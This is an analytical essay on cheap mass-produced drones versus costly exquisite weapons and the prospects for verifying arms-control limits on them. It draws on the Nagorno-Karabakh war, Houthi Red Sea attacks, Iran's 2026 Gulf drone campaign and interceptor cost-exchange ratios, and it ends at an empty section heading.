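# Cheap mass, exquisite weapons and the prospects for AI arms control

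## Cheap mass, exquisite systems and arms control

Armed forces can buy striking power as a few very capable weapons or as many cheap ones that they expect to lose. The United States is doing both. An F-35A stealth fighter costs $92 million in the newest contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *F-35 costs jump in latest production lots*, and the Pentagon plans to buy 148 F-35s in each of two production lots. *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (Lopez, 2025) describes the Drone Dominance Program's plan to buy 30,000 small attack drones at $5,000 each in a first round, with later rounds rising to 150,000 drones at $2,300 each. At the first-round price, 18,400 drones would cost as much as one F-35A. The drones fly only kilometres and the fighter many hundreds of kilometres, so they do very different work, but they compete for the same budget.

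The fighter is an exquisite system, a highly capable weapon or platform that is costly, slow to build and in service only in relatively small numbers. Lockheed Martin's *F-35 Breaks Delivery Record, Continues Combat Success in 2025* (2026) gives a record output of 191 aircraft for the year and a worldwide fleet of almost 1,300. The drones are cheap mass, meaning large numbers of inexpensive guided weapons, many of which commanders expect to lose. The first American orders are for FPV (first-person-view) drones, which a pilot flies by video from a nose camera, usually into the target. Cheap mass also includes larger one-way attack drones, which fly to a target and explode on it.

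Arms control developed for missiles, warships and tanks, which states build slowly and find hard to hide. Other weapons can be assembled by a small factory from commercial parts. Whether any of it applies to them depends on why they became cheap and what an outsider can learn about them.

### How precision became cheap

For most of the twentieth century, few weapons were accurate. *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024) notes that in the Second World War fewer than 20 percent of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of their targets. Greater accuracy required satellites or aircraft to find a target, a platform to get within range, a munition that could steer, and people trained to use them together. Each part was expensive. The United States paid for the combination by shrinking its forces, and for decades few other countries could match it. Costs kept rising. The US Air Force first planned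 to buy 750 F-22 fighters but stopped at 187, and the Navy planned 32 Zumwalt-class destroyers but cut the order to three.

Those two examples come from Hammes (2014), in *The Future of Warfare*, an essay that contrasted "small, many, and smart" weapons with "few and exquisite" ones. T. X. Hammes, a researcher at the US National Defense University, had noticed that the drones flown by farmers and wedding photographers already contained most of the parts of a guided weapon. Such a weapon has to track its own position, locate its target and correct its course. A satellite-navigation module does the first, a small camera can help with the second, and a cheap processor running autopilot software does the third. All of these were on open sale and getting cheaper. Hammes (2020), in *Key Technologies and the Revolution of Small, Smart, and Cheap*, describes an autonomous drone that a University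 of Virginia team built in 2014 for $800. The team printed the airframe in a day and added an electric motor, two batteries and an Android phone for guidance. The drone had a range of about 30 miles.

Weapons used in large numbers also do not need to be as reliable. Hammes argued that if half a swarm fails, the other half may still overwhelm the defence, so the maker can avoid much of the expense of making military equipment reliable.

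The forecast has held up fairly well, though not in every detail. Hammes expected 3D printing to drive much of the fall in prices. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, instead credits mass-produced Chinese motors, batteries and electronics, which let Russia and Ukraine build millions of drones a year. American procurement rules forbid those parts, which has slowed deliveries. By August 25, 2026, after the deadline for the whole order, the first-round winners had delivered 13,440 of 22,320 drones. Interviewed in the Atlantic Council's *Small, smart, many and cheaper* (2024), Hammes said he thought the general trend had held and was surprised by how quickly users had adapted, especially in Ukraine.

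Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, extends the argument with the term "precise mass", meaning cheap mass that is also accurate. Armed forces used to choose between quantity and precision, but in his view the same inexpensive weapon can now supply both. Horowitz and Schwartz still see a role for exquisite systems. Submarines and stealth aircraft can survive because they are hard to find, and even accurate drones can't hit a target that nobody has located. They recommend a mix of cheap and exquisite systems, partly because shooting down drones with million-dollar missiles is "a losing proposition over time".

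Others doubt that so much has changed. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* argues that cheap drones are important but concedes that several senior US Army leaders have played them down and that other sceptics see only another shift in the balance between offence and defence. The Pentagon is buying drones without waiting for this debate to be settled. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that its goal is more than 200,000 small drones by 2027. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for $50 billion in October 2026 to expand autonomous and robotic systems.

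### Cheap, numerous, autonomous

A weapon can easily have some of these three properties without the others, though writers on drones often treat them as one. Autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated, are older than cheap drones. By 1979 the United States had fielded the CAPTOR mine, a capsule anchored to the sea floor that launched a torpedo when it detected the right kind of target within about 8 km. In the 1990s Israel developed the Harpy to attack radars. It is a loitering munition, a one-way weapon that can circle while it (or its operator) looks for a target. The Harpy is expendable, but Hammes judged that only a well-funded state could afford to deploy it in quantity.

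A weapon can be cheap, numerous or autonomous without being all three. The United States built around 300,000 military aircraft during the Second World War, but they were not cheap, and aircrew flew them. The small drones that the Islamic State group used in some 80 attacks between October 2016 and January 2017 were cheap but not numerous. The ordinary FPV drone is cheap and numerous, but a person steers it.

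The distinction matters because a rule that limits one property may not limit the others. For example, a cap on drone numbers would permit any degree of autonomy, and a requirement for human control would permit a million piloted drones. The two rules would also need different evidence of compliance, since an inspector can at least count airframes, but identical airframes may carry different software.

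### What arms control is for

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the classic account, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argue that enemies share some interests and can cooperate on military matters to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and less expensive to prepare for. Such cooperation does not require trust, friendship or even a reduction in weapons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) instead divides the aims into disarmament, stability and advantage, and argues that governments usually pursue several at once. Its example is the Nixon administration's negotiation of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against missiles.

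Cheap weapons weaken one of these motives, the desire to save money. A state saves billions by giving up a bomber programme, but only the price of a few armoured vehicles by giving up a thousand FPV drones. The savings become significant only when the limit covers a very large force, which is also when compliance is hardest to check.

Agreements can bite at different points in a weapon's life:

- Possession: the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids states to have chemical weapons at all.
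- Number: American and Soviet negotiators capped long-range missiles.
- Transfer: groups of supplier states restrict exports of weapons and their parts.
- Design: the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage and gun calibre of battleships.
- Use: the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited gas warfare but let states keep their stocks.

Different kinds of limits need different evidence. A numerical cap requires a count that stays reliable long enough to matter. The danger is breakout, in which one party builds a militarily important quantity of the limited weapon before others can detect it and respond. Breakout in battleships took years of visible shipyard work, but drone production can expand much faster if the parts are available.

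### Why checking is hard even when weapons are scarce

Verification is the gathering and judging of evidence on whether parties are keeping an agreement. If inspectors could go everywhere, secret rearmament would be close to impossible. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states rarely agree to this because access that reveals compliance also reveals other secrets. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles has also learned how to attack the base.

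They set this out in a model with one state that might arm secretly and another that watches it. A deal without inspections can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects a round that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most the deal can offer as a reward for compliance. W is what the cheat could expect from a conflict once newly armed, V is what it would get after the deal collapsed, k is the cost of arming, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward a cheat risks losing, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

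If τ is too low, inspections can raise it, but they also shift the likely outcome of a war in favor of the inspecting state. When that shift is large, the inspecting state may do better by breaking the deal and exploiting what it has learned. In severe cases, no level of access is both informative enough for the inspecting state and safe enough for the inspected one.

Coe and Vaynman did not build their model for drones, but it can be applied to cheap mass. A low k makes cheating more tempting, and small weapons are hard to see from outside, which lowers τ. But a few hundred hidden drones add little to W, so a cheater would have to build on a large scale, which is easier to notice.

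Coe and Vaynman draw their historical evidence from three contests that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections, although it had little left to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to be sure that Germany was weak, and Britain resisted them for fear of exposing its own weakness. The most successful interwar agreement covered only the building of capital ships, which countries could monitor through spying. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

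Size has mattered so much because large weapons can be monitored from outside, while small ones tend to require access for inspectors. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, explains that monitoring from outside, by satellite for instance, adds no new danger, because the satellites pass overhead with or without a treaty. Access can do harm. Some of that harm is avoidable, for example by using instruments that confirm a warhead is genuine without revealing its design, but some is unavoidable, because a list of bases to inspect also shows an adversary what to target.

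The trade-off cannot be a complete explanation, because governments must first want an agreement. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger doubts that there would be much momentum for talks even before inspection became an issue.

### Distinguishability, integration and the dead zone

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so the term "dual use" explains little about which weapons states manage to control. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) replaces it with two measures, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on what the two versions look like, whether they share a production line, where their owners deploy them, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. Integration is how deeply a technology is built into the armed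 forces and the civilian economy. Inspections expose more when integration is high, because an inspector who enters a factory making widely used components also learns about everything else that contains them.

Low price is one of their two signs of high integration, along with range of use. Cheapness therefore both increases the number of objects to count and spreads a technology into places that states do not want foreigners to see.

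| | Niche technology | Widely integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Best prospects: few problems of detection or disclosure. Example: long-range ballistic missiles since 1970 | Modest prospects: states watch from outside or restrict inspections. Example: warships |
| Hard to distinguish | Modest prospects: states accept intrusive inspection of a narrow set of activities. Example: nuclear technology | "Dead zone": checking needs close access, and close access exposes too much. Example: cyber weapons |

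A technology can move between these categories. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. At the time, Soviet military and civilian rockets shared boosters and launch sites, so Washington asked to inspect both military and civilian facilities, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles sat in hardened silos, while space launchers had grown larger and still flew from well-known pads. American negotiators dropped the demand for inspections, and the first limits on long-range missiles followed. Better satellites helped, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 estimate in which US intelligence stressed how different the rockets had become.

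By contrast, talks on anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, and so did two later rounds in the 1980s. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and in the first talks Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The United States refused, but found no way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Worsening relations are a rival explanation for the failure, although the dispute over the shuttle had stalled negotiations before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

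The dead zone is a strong claim based on few cases, since Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies over 29 periods and put only five of those periods in it. One of the five, biotechnology, did produce the Biological Weapons Convention, but without verification. For another, motor vehicles, they list no agreements but also no failed talks, which may just mean that nobody wanted an agreement. They also compare technologies with all else equal, so their theory describes the obstacles to an agreement and does not predict that governments will never sign one.

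They place drones since 2006 in the dead zone. If that is right, verified limits on cheap mass should fail wherever states attempt them, and autonomy, which may exist only in software, should be even harder to limit. But a cap on numbers, an export rule and a ban on use require different checks. The following sections use wars and treaties to examine whether any of these limits can be verified through what an inspector could see from outside, count or test, without access that no army would grant.

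## Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020: what drones did and did not decide

Nagorno-Karabakh is a mountainous region inside Azerbaijan's internationally recognised borders. After a first war that ended in 1994, ethnic Armenian separatists controlled the region and seven surrounding districts. No member of the United Nations recognised their republic, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Azerbaijan attacked on September 27, 2020. After 44 days of fighting, Russia brokered a truce under which Armenia gave up large areas of territory and some 2,000 Russian peacekeepers moved in.

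Azerbaijan released videos of its drone strikes during the war and showed them on digital billboards in Baku. Many observers concluded that drones had won the war. European Security & Defence (2021), a defence magazine, called the conflict the first modern war "primarily decided by unmanned weapons". Rubin (2020), in *The Second Nagorno-Karabakh War*, also credited drones with forcing Armenia to accept the ceasefire, though he suspected that electronic warfare against Armenian radars had made their success possible. The claim matters for arms control because a government that thinks drones can win wars by themselves has little reason to accept limits on them.

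### From air defences to supply lines

The best known of Azerbaijan's weapons was the Bayraktar TB2, a reusable Turkish drone piloted from the ground. It carries small guided munitions that could hit targets up to 8 km away. Azerbaijan acquired it only in 2020, perhaps as late as June, according to *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. Azerbaijan also had Israeli loitering munitions. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), by Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, lists 50 Harops, 80 Orbiter 1Ks and 100 SkyStrikers. The oldest aircraft in the campaign were Antonov An-2s, Soviet biplanes better known as crop dusters. Azerbaijan had fitted about 60 of them with remote controls.

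The An-2s flew to the front as bait. When Armenian crews switched on their radars to track the planes, the signals revealed the positions of the air defence batteries. Loitering munitions and radar-seeking missiles then attacked the batteries, while a Turkish electronic warfare system blinded radars that were still working. Oryx (2020), a research group that catalogues equipment losses from photographs and video, attributes 16 of the 20 destroyed Osa short-range missile vehicles to the TB2. When Oryx could identify the weapon that hit parts of the longer-range S-300 system, that weapon was usually a loitering munition.

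After the first days, Azerbaijan struck air defences less often, and most of its drone attacks hit artillery, armoured reserves and supplies well behind the front line. *44 days over Nagorno-Karabakh*, a study from the French military research institute IRSEM, describes unguided guns and rocket launchers as the Armenians' main asset, which made them an obvious target. CACI Analyst (2021), a journal on Central Asia and the Caucasus, reports that TB2s also found command posts and infantry leaving their vehicles at assembly areas, and that loitering munitions then attacked them. By the third week, Armenian troops at the front were running low on ammunition and reinforcements were not arriving.

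Azerbaijan had less success against the supply line with a more powerful weapon, the Israeli LORA ballistic missile. It fired one on October 2 at a bridge connecting Armenia to Nagorno-Karabakh, but CSIS found that the strike did not disable the bridge.

### What the photographs can prove

Neither government released reliable figures. On October 9, for example, Azerbaijan's defence ministry cut its running total of destroyed air defence targets to 27, two days after claiming 61. To see what the available evidence could support, the military analyst Eado Hecht (2022), in *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War*, compared the Armenian equipment listed as destroyed by drones in Oryx's October 2021 catalogue with the totals that Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, announced after the war.

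The photographed losses came to nearly 60 percent of the destroyed equipment that Aliyev claimed. Drones destroyed 563 of the photographed items, or 75 percent, which is at least 45 percent or so of Aliyev's total and about 13 items a day over 44 days. Hecht then assumed that drones had destroyed the same share of the unphotographed items, which raised the rate to about 22 a day. He considered neither rate overwhelming. Artillery made up 38 percent of the photographed drone kills, trucks 28 percent, and tanks and other armoured vehicles 22 percent.

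The sample is biased towards successes. Azerbaijan published only its hits, so nobody can calculate how often the drones failed. Drones also film their own attacks, while guns and most other ground weapons do not, which probably inflates the drones' share of the photographed losses. But drones must also have destroyed some equipment in strikes whose footage Azerbaijan never released, which would understate their share. Hecht thought this likely for most of the trucks, which burned too far behind the front for artillery to be a plausible cause.

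The sources differ widely on Armenian tank losses. APA's *Azerbaijani President reveals number of destroyed equipment of the Armenian army* quotes Aliyev as claiming 287 destroyed and 79 captured. Oryx's current list has 146 destroyed and 103 captured. Aliyev's total is much higher, but he claimed fewer captured tanks than Oryx has since documented, so he did not inflate every number. A tank that Azerbaijan first hit and then captured could be counted in either category. Oryx attributes about 85 of the destroyed tanks to the TB2, 13 to loitering munitions and 23 to Spike anti-tank missiles, and does not explain the rest.

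The same list shows that Azerbaijan captured 796 of the 1,676 Armenian vehicles and heavy weapons lost, almost as many as the 844 destroyed. The strike videos do not convey this. Soldiers had to reach the equipment to capture it, although drones may well have driven crews to abandon it.

### A hard ground war against a weak air defence

Azerbaijan has admitted to at least 2,900 dead. Almost 4,000 Armenians died or went missing, less than one and a half times as many. Hecht regards this small difference as the best evidence against the idea that Azerbaijani troops merely followed their drones to victory. Their first ground attacks failed to break through, and they suffered further defeats even after they had broken through. *The casualties of war*, which compares registered deaths in 2020 with earlier trends, suggests an even narrower gap. It estimates about 3,400 excess deaths among people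 aged 15–49 in Azerbaijan, 2,800 in Armenia and 310 in Nagorno-Karabakh. Covid-19 was spreading at the same time, so these figures are only a rough check on the official ones.

Fog kept drones out of much of the battle for the hilltop city of Shusha, which settled the war. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines to reach the city, where some 2,000 Armenian troops were waiting with tanks and artillery. The attackers fought through the streets with rocket-propelled grenades and portable anti-tank missiles, supported by their own artillery, and Armenia accepted a truce soon after the city fell. But by then drone attacks had been wearing down the defending army for six weeks.

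Armenian air defences were poorly suited to stopping Azerbaijan's drones. The Osa and Strela-10 could not reach a TB2 before it came within range to fire. Larger systems such as the Kub, Krug and S-300 filter out small, slow objects so that operators do not chase birds, and this filtered out drones too. Only the Tor, a modern short-range system, was a danger to the TB2 and the loitering munitions, and Armenia apparently had about six Tors for the whole region. They did not cover one another. In one case, an Azerbaijani drone tracked a Tor from a safe distance until the Tor folded its antenna and drove into a garage, and several loitering munitions then struck the building. A Russian jamming system, the Polye-21, disrupted Azerbaijan's drones, but CSIS reports that this lasted only four days.

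Armenian commanders had some reason for confidence. After a skirmish in July 2020, an Armenian general said the army had shot down more than a dozen Israeli drones in a few days. Loitering munitions must fly through the fire of ordinary anti-aircraft guns to reach their targets, whereas Azerbaijan's newly acquired TB2 could shoot from a distance. Hecht thinks this may explain why Azerbaijan's drones later did better, but also suggests that Azerbaijan may have held back most of its loitering munitions in earlier clashes.

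He concludes that Azerbaijan could not have achieved what it did without drones, but that drones did not win the war by themselves. He sees no way to calculate their contribution more exactly. Kofman (2020) similarly saw an evolution in air power that confirmed what aircraft have long done to large ground forces with poor air defences.

Azerbaijan lost the first war over Nagorno-Karabakh in the early 1990s, even though it had an air force and Armenia had practically none. *Technological determinism or strategic advantage?* attributes the different outcome in 2020 largely to politics. Azerbaijan fought the first war during a struggle for power in Baku, while in 2020 Armenia's new government was at odds with the old elite. Azerbaijan had also spent its oil money on the army, raising the military budget from $213 million in 2003 to $2.33 billion in 2015. The two wars show that an advantage in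 the air is not enough to win, but not that Azerbaijan would have won in 2020 without one.

### Hiding and finding

Calcara and colleagues offer a general theory of when drones succeed. They argue that since the 1960s, sensors and missiles have become so good that either side can probably destroy whatever it can find in the air or on the ground. Aircraft and air defences therefore compete to find the enemy without being found. A radar has to transmit to search, which reveals its position. An aircraft stands out against an empty sky and can survive little damage. Each side needs jamming, decoys, secure communications and well-trained people to manage these risks, and a drone needs this support as much as a crewed aircraft does.

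They tested the theory against three common claims about drones, using the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh:

- Drones favour the attacker. If so, they should get through air defences with few losses, or destroy them. Azerbaijan's did, but similar drones fell in large numbers in Libya and Syria, and Armenia shot down some once it had deployed better systems late in the war.
- Drones help the weak. If so, the weaker side should rely on them most. In 2020 Azerbaijan was outspending Armenia on defence by more than three to one and had extensive Turkish help. Armenia, as it began to lose, turned to ballistic missiles instead.
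- Drones make close combat unnecessary. The fighting in the trenches and in Shusha contradicts this.

Calcara and colleagues concluded that drones had not revolutionised war. Their argument that results depend on each side's skill explains well why the same aircraft did so much better in one war than in another. But it is hard to refute, because success can always be put down to the attacker's skill and failure to the defender's. Their study also covered only aircraft weighing more than 600 kg. Azerbaijan had a few hundred smaller loitering munitions, not enough to show what happens when an attacker sends more weapons than a defender can shoot at.

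Later wars support the first and third parts of the theory. In Ukraine, Russian air defences and jamming ended the TB2's early success, and infantry still had to take and hold ground. The second part, that drones do not help the weaker side, has held up less well. Ukraine turned to millions of small drones when it was short of artillery shells. In 2021, when rebels were advancing on its capital, the Ethiopian government bought armed drones abroad and used them to cut the rebels' supply road. The Houthis in Yemen, who had almost no air force, used drones to strike deep inside Saudi Arabia.

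Cheap mass also makes hiding less important, because the attacker expects to lose most of what it sends. Heavy losses therefore no longer show that an attack has failed. Hecht foresaw part of this when he predicted that smaller drones would get through improved air defences that could stop the TB2, though each would carry a smaller warhead. But he was too optimistic in thinking that armies would solve the technical problem of stopping small drones "fairly easily".

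### More states and groups with air power

Hecht argues that drones brought a strategic revolution but not a tactical one. Azerbaijan's results were no better than those of well-handled air forces in earlier wars, and he thinks an air force like Israel's would have done at least as well with its heavier bombs. The revolution is strategic, in his view, because drones are cheap, simple and available. For the United States or Israel, they were a useful addition to an already powerful air force. For Azerbaijan they were a radical improvement, and they gave Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, air power when it had almost none before. Kofman, writing for Russia Matters, likewise argues that drones give small and middle powers the benefits of air power at a much lower cost.

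This is compatible with much of what Calcara and colleagues found. They asked whether drones helped the weaker side, and in 2020 the richer side had the drones. Hecht compares what a state can do with drones with what it could have afforded without them.

The TB2 was cheap only compared with crewed aircraft. It is a large, reusable machine that needs trained crews and reliable radio links, closer to a light aircraft than to an FPV drone. It should therefore be fairly easy to count, yet Calcara and colleagues had to list the number of TB2s in Azerbaijan's fleet as unknown, even after a war that the drones had filmed. Smaller weapons are even harder to count. Oryx documented 255 lost Armenian tanks, almost all with individual photographs, but it does not count loitering munitions. The An-2s raise the problem of distinguishability, because before conversion each was an ordinary biplane of a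 type that farmers use.

As air power spreads, an agreement also has to cover more parties. A limit on bombers could once accomplish much with the consent of the few governments that could afford them. A limit on armed drones would need the consent of middling powers such as Azerbaijan and of suppliers such as Turkey and Israel. It would still leave out groups like Hezbollah, which don't take part in treaty talks and would have to be restrained through the states that arm them.

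## The Red Sea and the Gulf: the cost of stopping cheap drones

Azerbaijan never had enough loitering munitions to exhaust a defender. The Houthis in Yemen, and later Iran, attacked with far more weapons, and their opponents had some of the best air defences in the world. These defences shot down most of the drones, but some of the missiles they fired cost more than a hundred times as much as their targets. The time it takes to replace missiles has mattered more than the money. Many commentators are partly right that cheap drones can bankrupt a rich defender, but their usual example, a Patriot missile fired at a single drone, was the exception in the Gulf.

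### The Red Sea, 2023–25

The Houthis control the Yemeni coast near the Bab el-Mandeb strait, which ships must pass through to reach the Suez Canal from the Indian Ocean. Soon after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, the Houthis began attacking ships with drones, missiles and uncrewed boats. On October 19 the American destroyer USS Carney spent 10 hours shooting down 15 drones and four cruise missiles. According to Task & Purpose's *In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles*, the US Navy then fired more air defence missiles in 15 months than it had in all the years since the 1991 Gulf War.

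TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* reports the count of munitions used in the Red Sea that Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, the head of the Navy's surface forces, disclosed in January 2025. Ships had fired 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 SM-6s, a combined 20 Evolved Sea Sparrows and SM-3s, and 160 rounds from their five-inch guns. An SM-2 costs up to $2.5 million and an SM-6 about $4.3 million, so those two types cost up to about $640 million. Bryan Clark, a retired naval officer at the Hudson Institute, put the total for interceptors at more than $1 billion. Interceptors were only a fraction of the total cost of operations. Bilmes (2025) estimates that American military activity in the wider region cost about $4.9 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, and that operations against the Houthis and elsewhere in the region cost another $2.8 billion to $5 billion in 2025.

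Navy ships probably didn't fire expensive missiles at most Houthi weapons. By the time McLane spoke, the Navy's ships, aircraft and submarines had engaged more than 400 drones and missiles, and he said the fleet was using about two rounds per incoming missile. At that rate, 220 missiles would be enough for only about 110 targets. Guns, aircraft and electronic jamming dealt with many of the others. By mid-2024 the Navy had turned to shooting down drones with air-launched Sidewinder missiles, which cost about $500,000 each, and Hellfires, which cost about $150,000. Guns were cheaper still, and Clark explains that small drones often came in too low or too close for a missile to hit. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* notes that the Navy used fewer of its expensive interceptors as it got better at using the alternatives.

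The Navy lost no ships, but the Houthis sank two merchant ships in 2024 and two more in July 2025. In December 2024, a Navy cruiser also shot down an American fighter by mistake. Traffic through the Suez Canal fell by about half in early 2024 as shipping companies sent their vessels around Africa. A high interception rate could not reassure those companies, because a single missile or drone can wreck a ship. The first long lull came in January 2025, when the Houthis announced a partial halt to their attacks after Israel and Hamas agreed to a ceasefire.

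### Iran's drones over the Gulf

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated mainly against the Gulf Arab states, several of which host American forces. Its most numerous weapon was the Shahed-136, a one-way attack drone that costs roughly $20,000 to $50,000, according to OPB's *Cheap drones are reshaping modern warfare — and catching the U.S. off guard* (2026).

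Kateryna Bondar compiled figures from defence ministries and open sources for CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf*. Drones made up about 71 percent of the strikes she recorded from March 1 to March 8. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) detected 1,422 drones and 246 missiles, more than half of the total. Iran launched 867 drones and 339 missiles on March 1, then between 190 and 392 a day. Bondar interprets this as an initial attempt to saturate the defences, followed by a pace that Iran could sustain. Drones accounted for about 85 percent of strikes on the UAE and Saudi Arabia but only about a third of those on Qatar, where Iran relied mainly on missiles.

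American, Israeli and Arab forces intercepted more than 90 percent of Iran's missiles and drones in the first weeks. JINSA's *The Eroding Shield* (2026) credits years of joint preparation and the 200 fighter aircraft that Washington sent to the region beforehand. Those that got through still did serious harm. One drone strike killed six American soldiers at an operations centre in Kuwait, Newsday reports. Another attack, probably also by drones, hit a radar in Jordan that serves THAAD, an American system for shooting down ballistic missiles.

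Fabian Hoffmann, a missile researcher at the University of Oslo, explains in *Why Cheap Drones Destroy Expensive Things* (Missile Matters) why slow drones on fairly predictable routes got through. The Gulf states had spent billions on defence against ballistic missiles, so many of their radars pointed upward. A Shahed can approach a few tens of metres above the ground, where such radars have difficulty detecting it. The success of Israel and its partners in stopping hundreds of Shaheds in 2024 and 2025 may also have made the problem look easier than it was. Those drones needed up to 10 hours to arrive and came from predictable directions, whereas the Gulf states are much closer to Iran than Israel is and have far more territory to cover.

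The first phase of the war lasted 39 days. A tentative ceasefire in June soon collapsed, and a pause in late July lasted only a few days. The fighting had not ended by December. Vigil Consilium's *Iran–Gulf weekly brief* (2026) lists three tankers struck in or near the Strait of Hormuz between December 2 and December 5 and describes continuing Houthi attacks on Saudi Arabia.

### Calculating the cost-exchange ratio

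The cost-exchange ratio compares what a defender spends to stop one attacking weapon with what that weapon cost:

cost-exchange ratio = (shots fired per kill × price per shot) ÷ price of the attacking weapon

A Shahed costs about $35,000, the middle of the usual price range. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, and crews often fire two at a target to improve the odds of a hit. Two interceptors cost about $8 million, roughly 230 times as much as the drone.

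Ukraine has since developed interceptor drones, cheap drones that destroy other drones in flight. Bondar gives their price as $2,000 to $4,000 and cites Ukrainian officials who report a success rate above 60 percent. At 60 percent, a defender needs an average of 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, attempts per kill, which costs $5,000 at $3,000 per interceptor. The cost ratio is now about 1 to 7 in the defender's favour.

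The same price advantage can make up for poor reliability. Four interceptor drones cost $12,000, about a third of the Shahed's price. If each has a 60 percent chance of success and their failures are independent, at least one of the four will succeed about 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.4⁴). The failures may not be independent, since bad weather or a gap in radar coverage could defeat all four at once.

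Fighter aircraft offer options between these extremes. Hoffmann puts a Sidewinder missile at $400,000 to $500,000 and an APKWS, a small guided rocket, at about $30,000. The table below is based on an assumed one shot per kill for both and excludes the cost of flying, which is up to $30,000 an hour for an F-15E.

| Defender's weapon | Shots per kill | Price per shot | Ratio against a $35,000 drone |
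|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | 2 | $4 million | 230 to 1 |
| Sidewinder | 1 | $450,000 | 13 to 1 |
| APKWS rocket | 1 | $30,000 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Interceptor drone | 1.7 | $3,000 | 1 to 7 |

The ratio therefore depends far more on which weapon the defender uses than on the price of the drone. To know what the Gulf campaign cost, we need to know which weapons stopped the drones.

### Most Patriots went after missiles

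No government has published a full account of the interceptors used, but *The Economist* estimated the number in *Gulf states are burning through interceptors* (2026). By mid-March the Gulf states, with American help, had reported shooting down at least 887 missiles and 2,581 drones. Hoffmann suggested that missile-defence systems such as Patriot had stopped only 5 to 10 percent of the drones. *The Economist* assumed two interceptors per missile and one for every 20 drones, which gives about 1,900 interceptors. With three per missile and one for every 10 drones, the total is almost 3,000.

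On either set of assumptions, more than 90 percent of the interceptors were fired at missiles. About 130 were fired at drones in the first case and about 260 in the second. Bruegel's *The costs and failures of air defence in the Iran conflict* (2026) says that the Gulf states used hundreds of Patriots to shoot down Shaheds. That is possible, but they would still be a small share of the total. The weak point in this calculation is Hoffmann's 5 to 10 percent, which is an expert's judgement rather than a count.

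Aircraft made most of the drone interceptions. On March 8 the UAE released footage of eight Shaheds being shot down, and The Aviationist (2026) concluded from the sound and rate of fire that Apache helicopters had hit them with 30 mm guns. Hoffmann estimates that an Apache costs $5,000 to $10,000 an hour to fly, plus a few thousand dollars for ammunition. He adds that most fighters were using APKWS rockets, which he thinks makes concerns about cost "largely moot" for that layer of the defence.

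If Patriots stop 5 percent of the drones at $4 million each and aircraft stop the rest with $30,000 rockets, the average cost is roughly $229,000 per drone, and the ratio is 6.5 to 1. If Patriots stop 10 percent, the ratio rises to about 12 to 1. Flying hours and missed shots would raise both ratios somewhat. In the first case, Patriots stop only one drone in 20 but account for seven-eighths of the cost, so a defender can save most of the money by finding a cheaper way to stop the few drones that get past the aircraft.

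Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reached a similar figure by a different method. In the first days of the war, the UAE reported shooting down 506 of 541 drones. Grieco assumed that each kill cost $500,000 to $1.5 million and concluded that the UAE had spent $20 to $28 for every dollar Iran spent on drones, according to Outside the Beltway's *The Logistics of Massive Air Defense*. This range is narrower than her assumptions justify, because she paired the cheapest interceptions with the cheapest Shaheds and the most expensive with the most expensive. Other pairings give ratios from about 9 to 70. Her later estimate for medium-range systems, which Hvylya takes from the Financial Times, is at least 10 to 1. That is still a heavy burden for the defender, but it is less than a twentieth of the Patriot figure.

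Grieco estimated that the UAE spent $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion on stopping 152 ballistic missiles, compared with $250 million to $760 million on stopping drones. She priced Iran's ballistic missiles at $1 million to $2 million each, so two Patriots cost 4 to 10 times as much as the missile they are fired at, depending on the exact prices. These missiles, which are not cheap mass by any usual standard, used up more of the Patriots than the Shaheds did.

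### The value of what a missile protects

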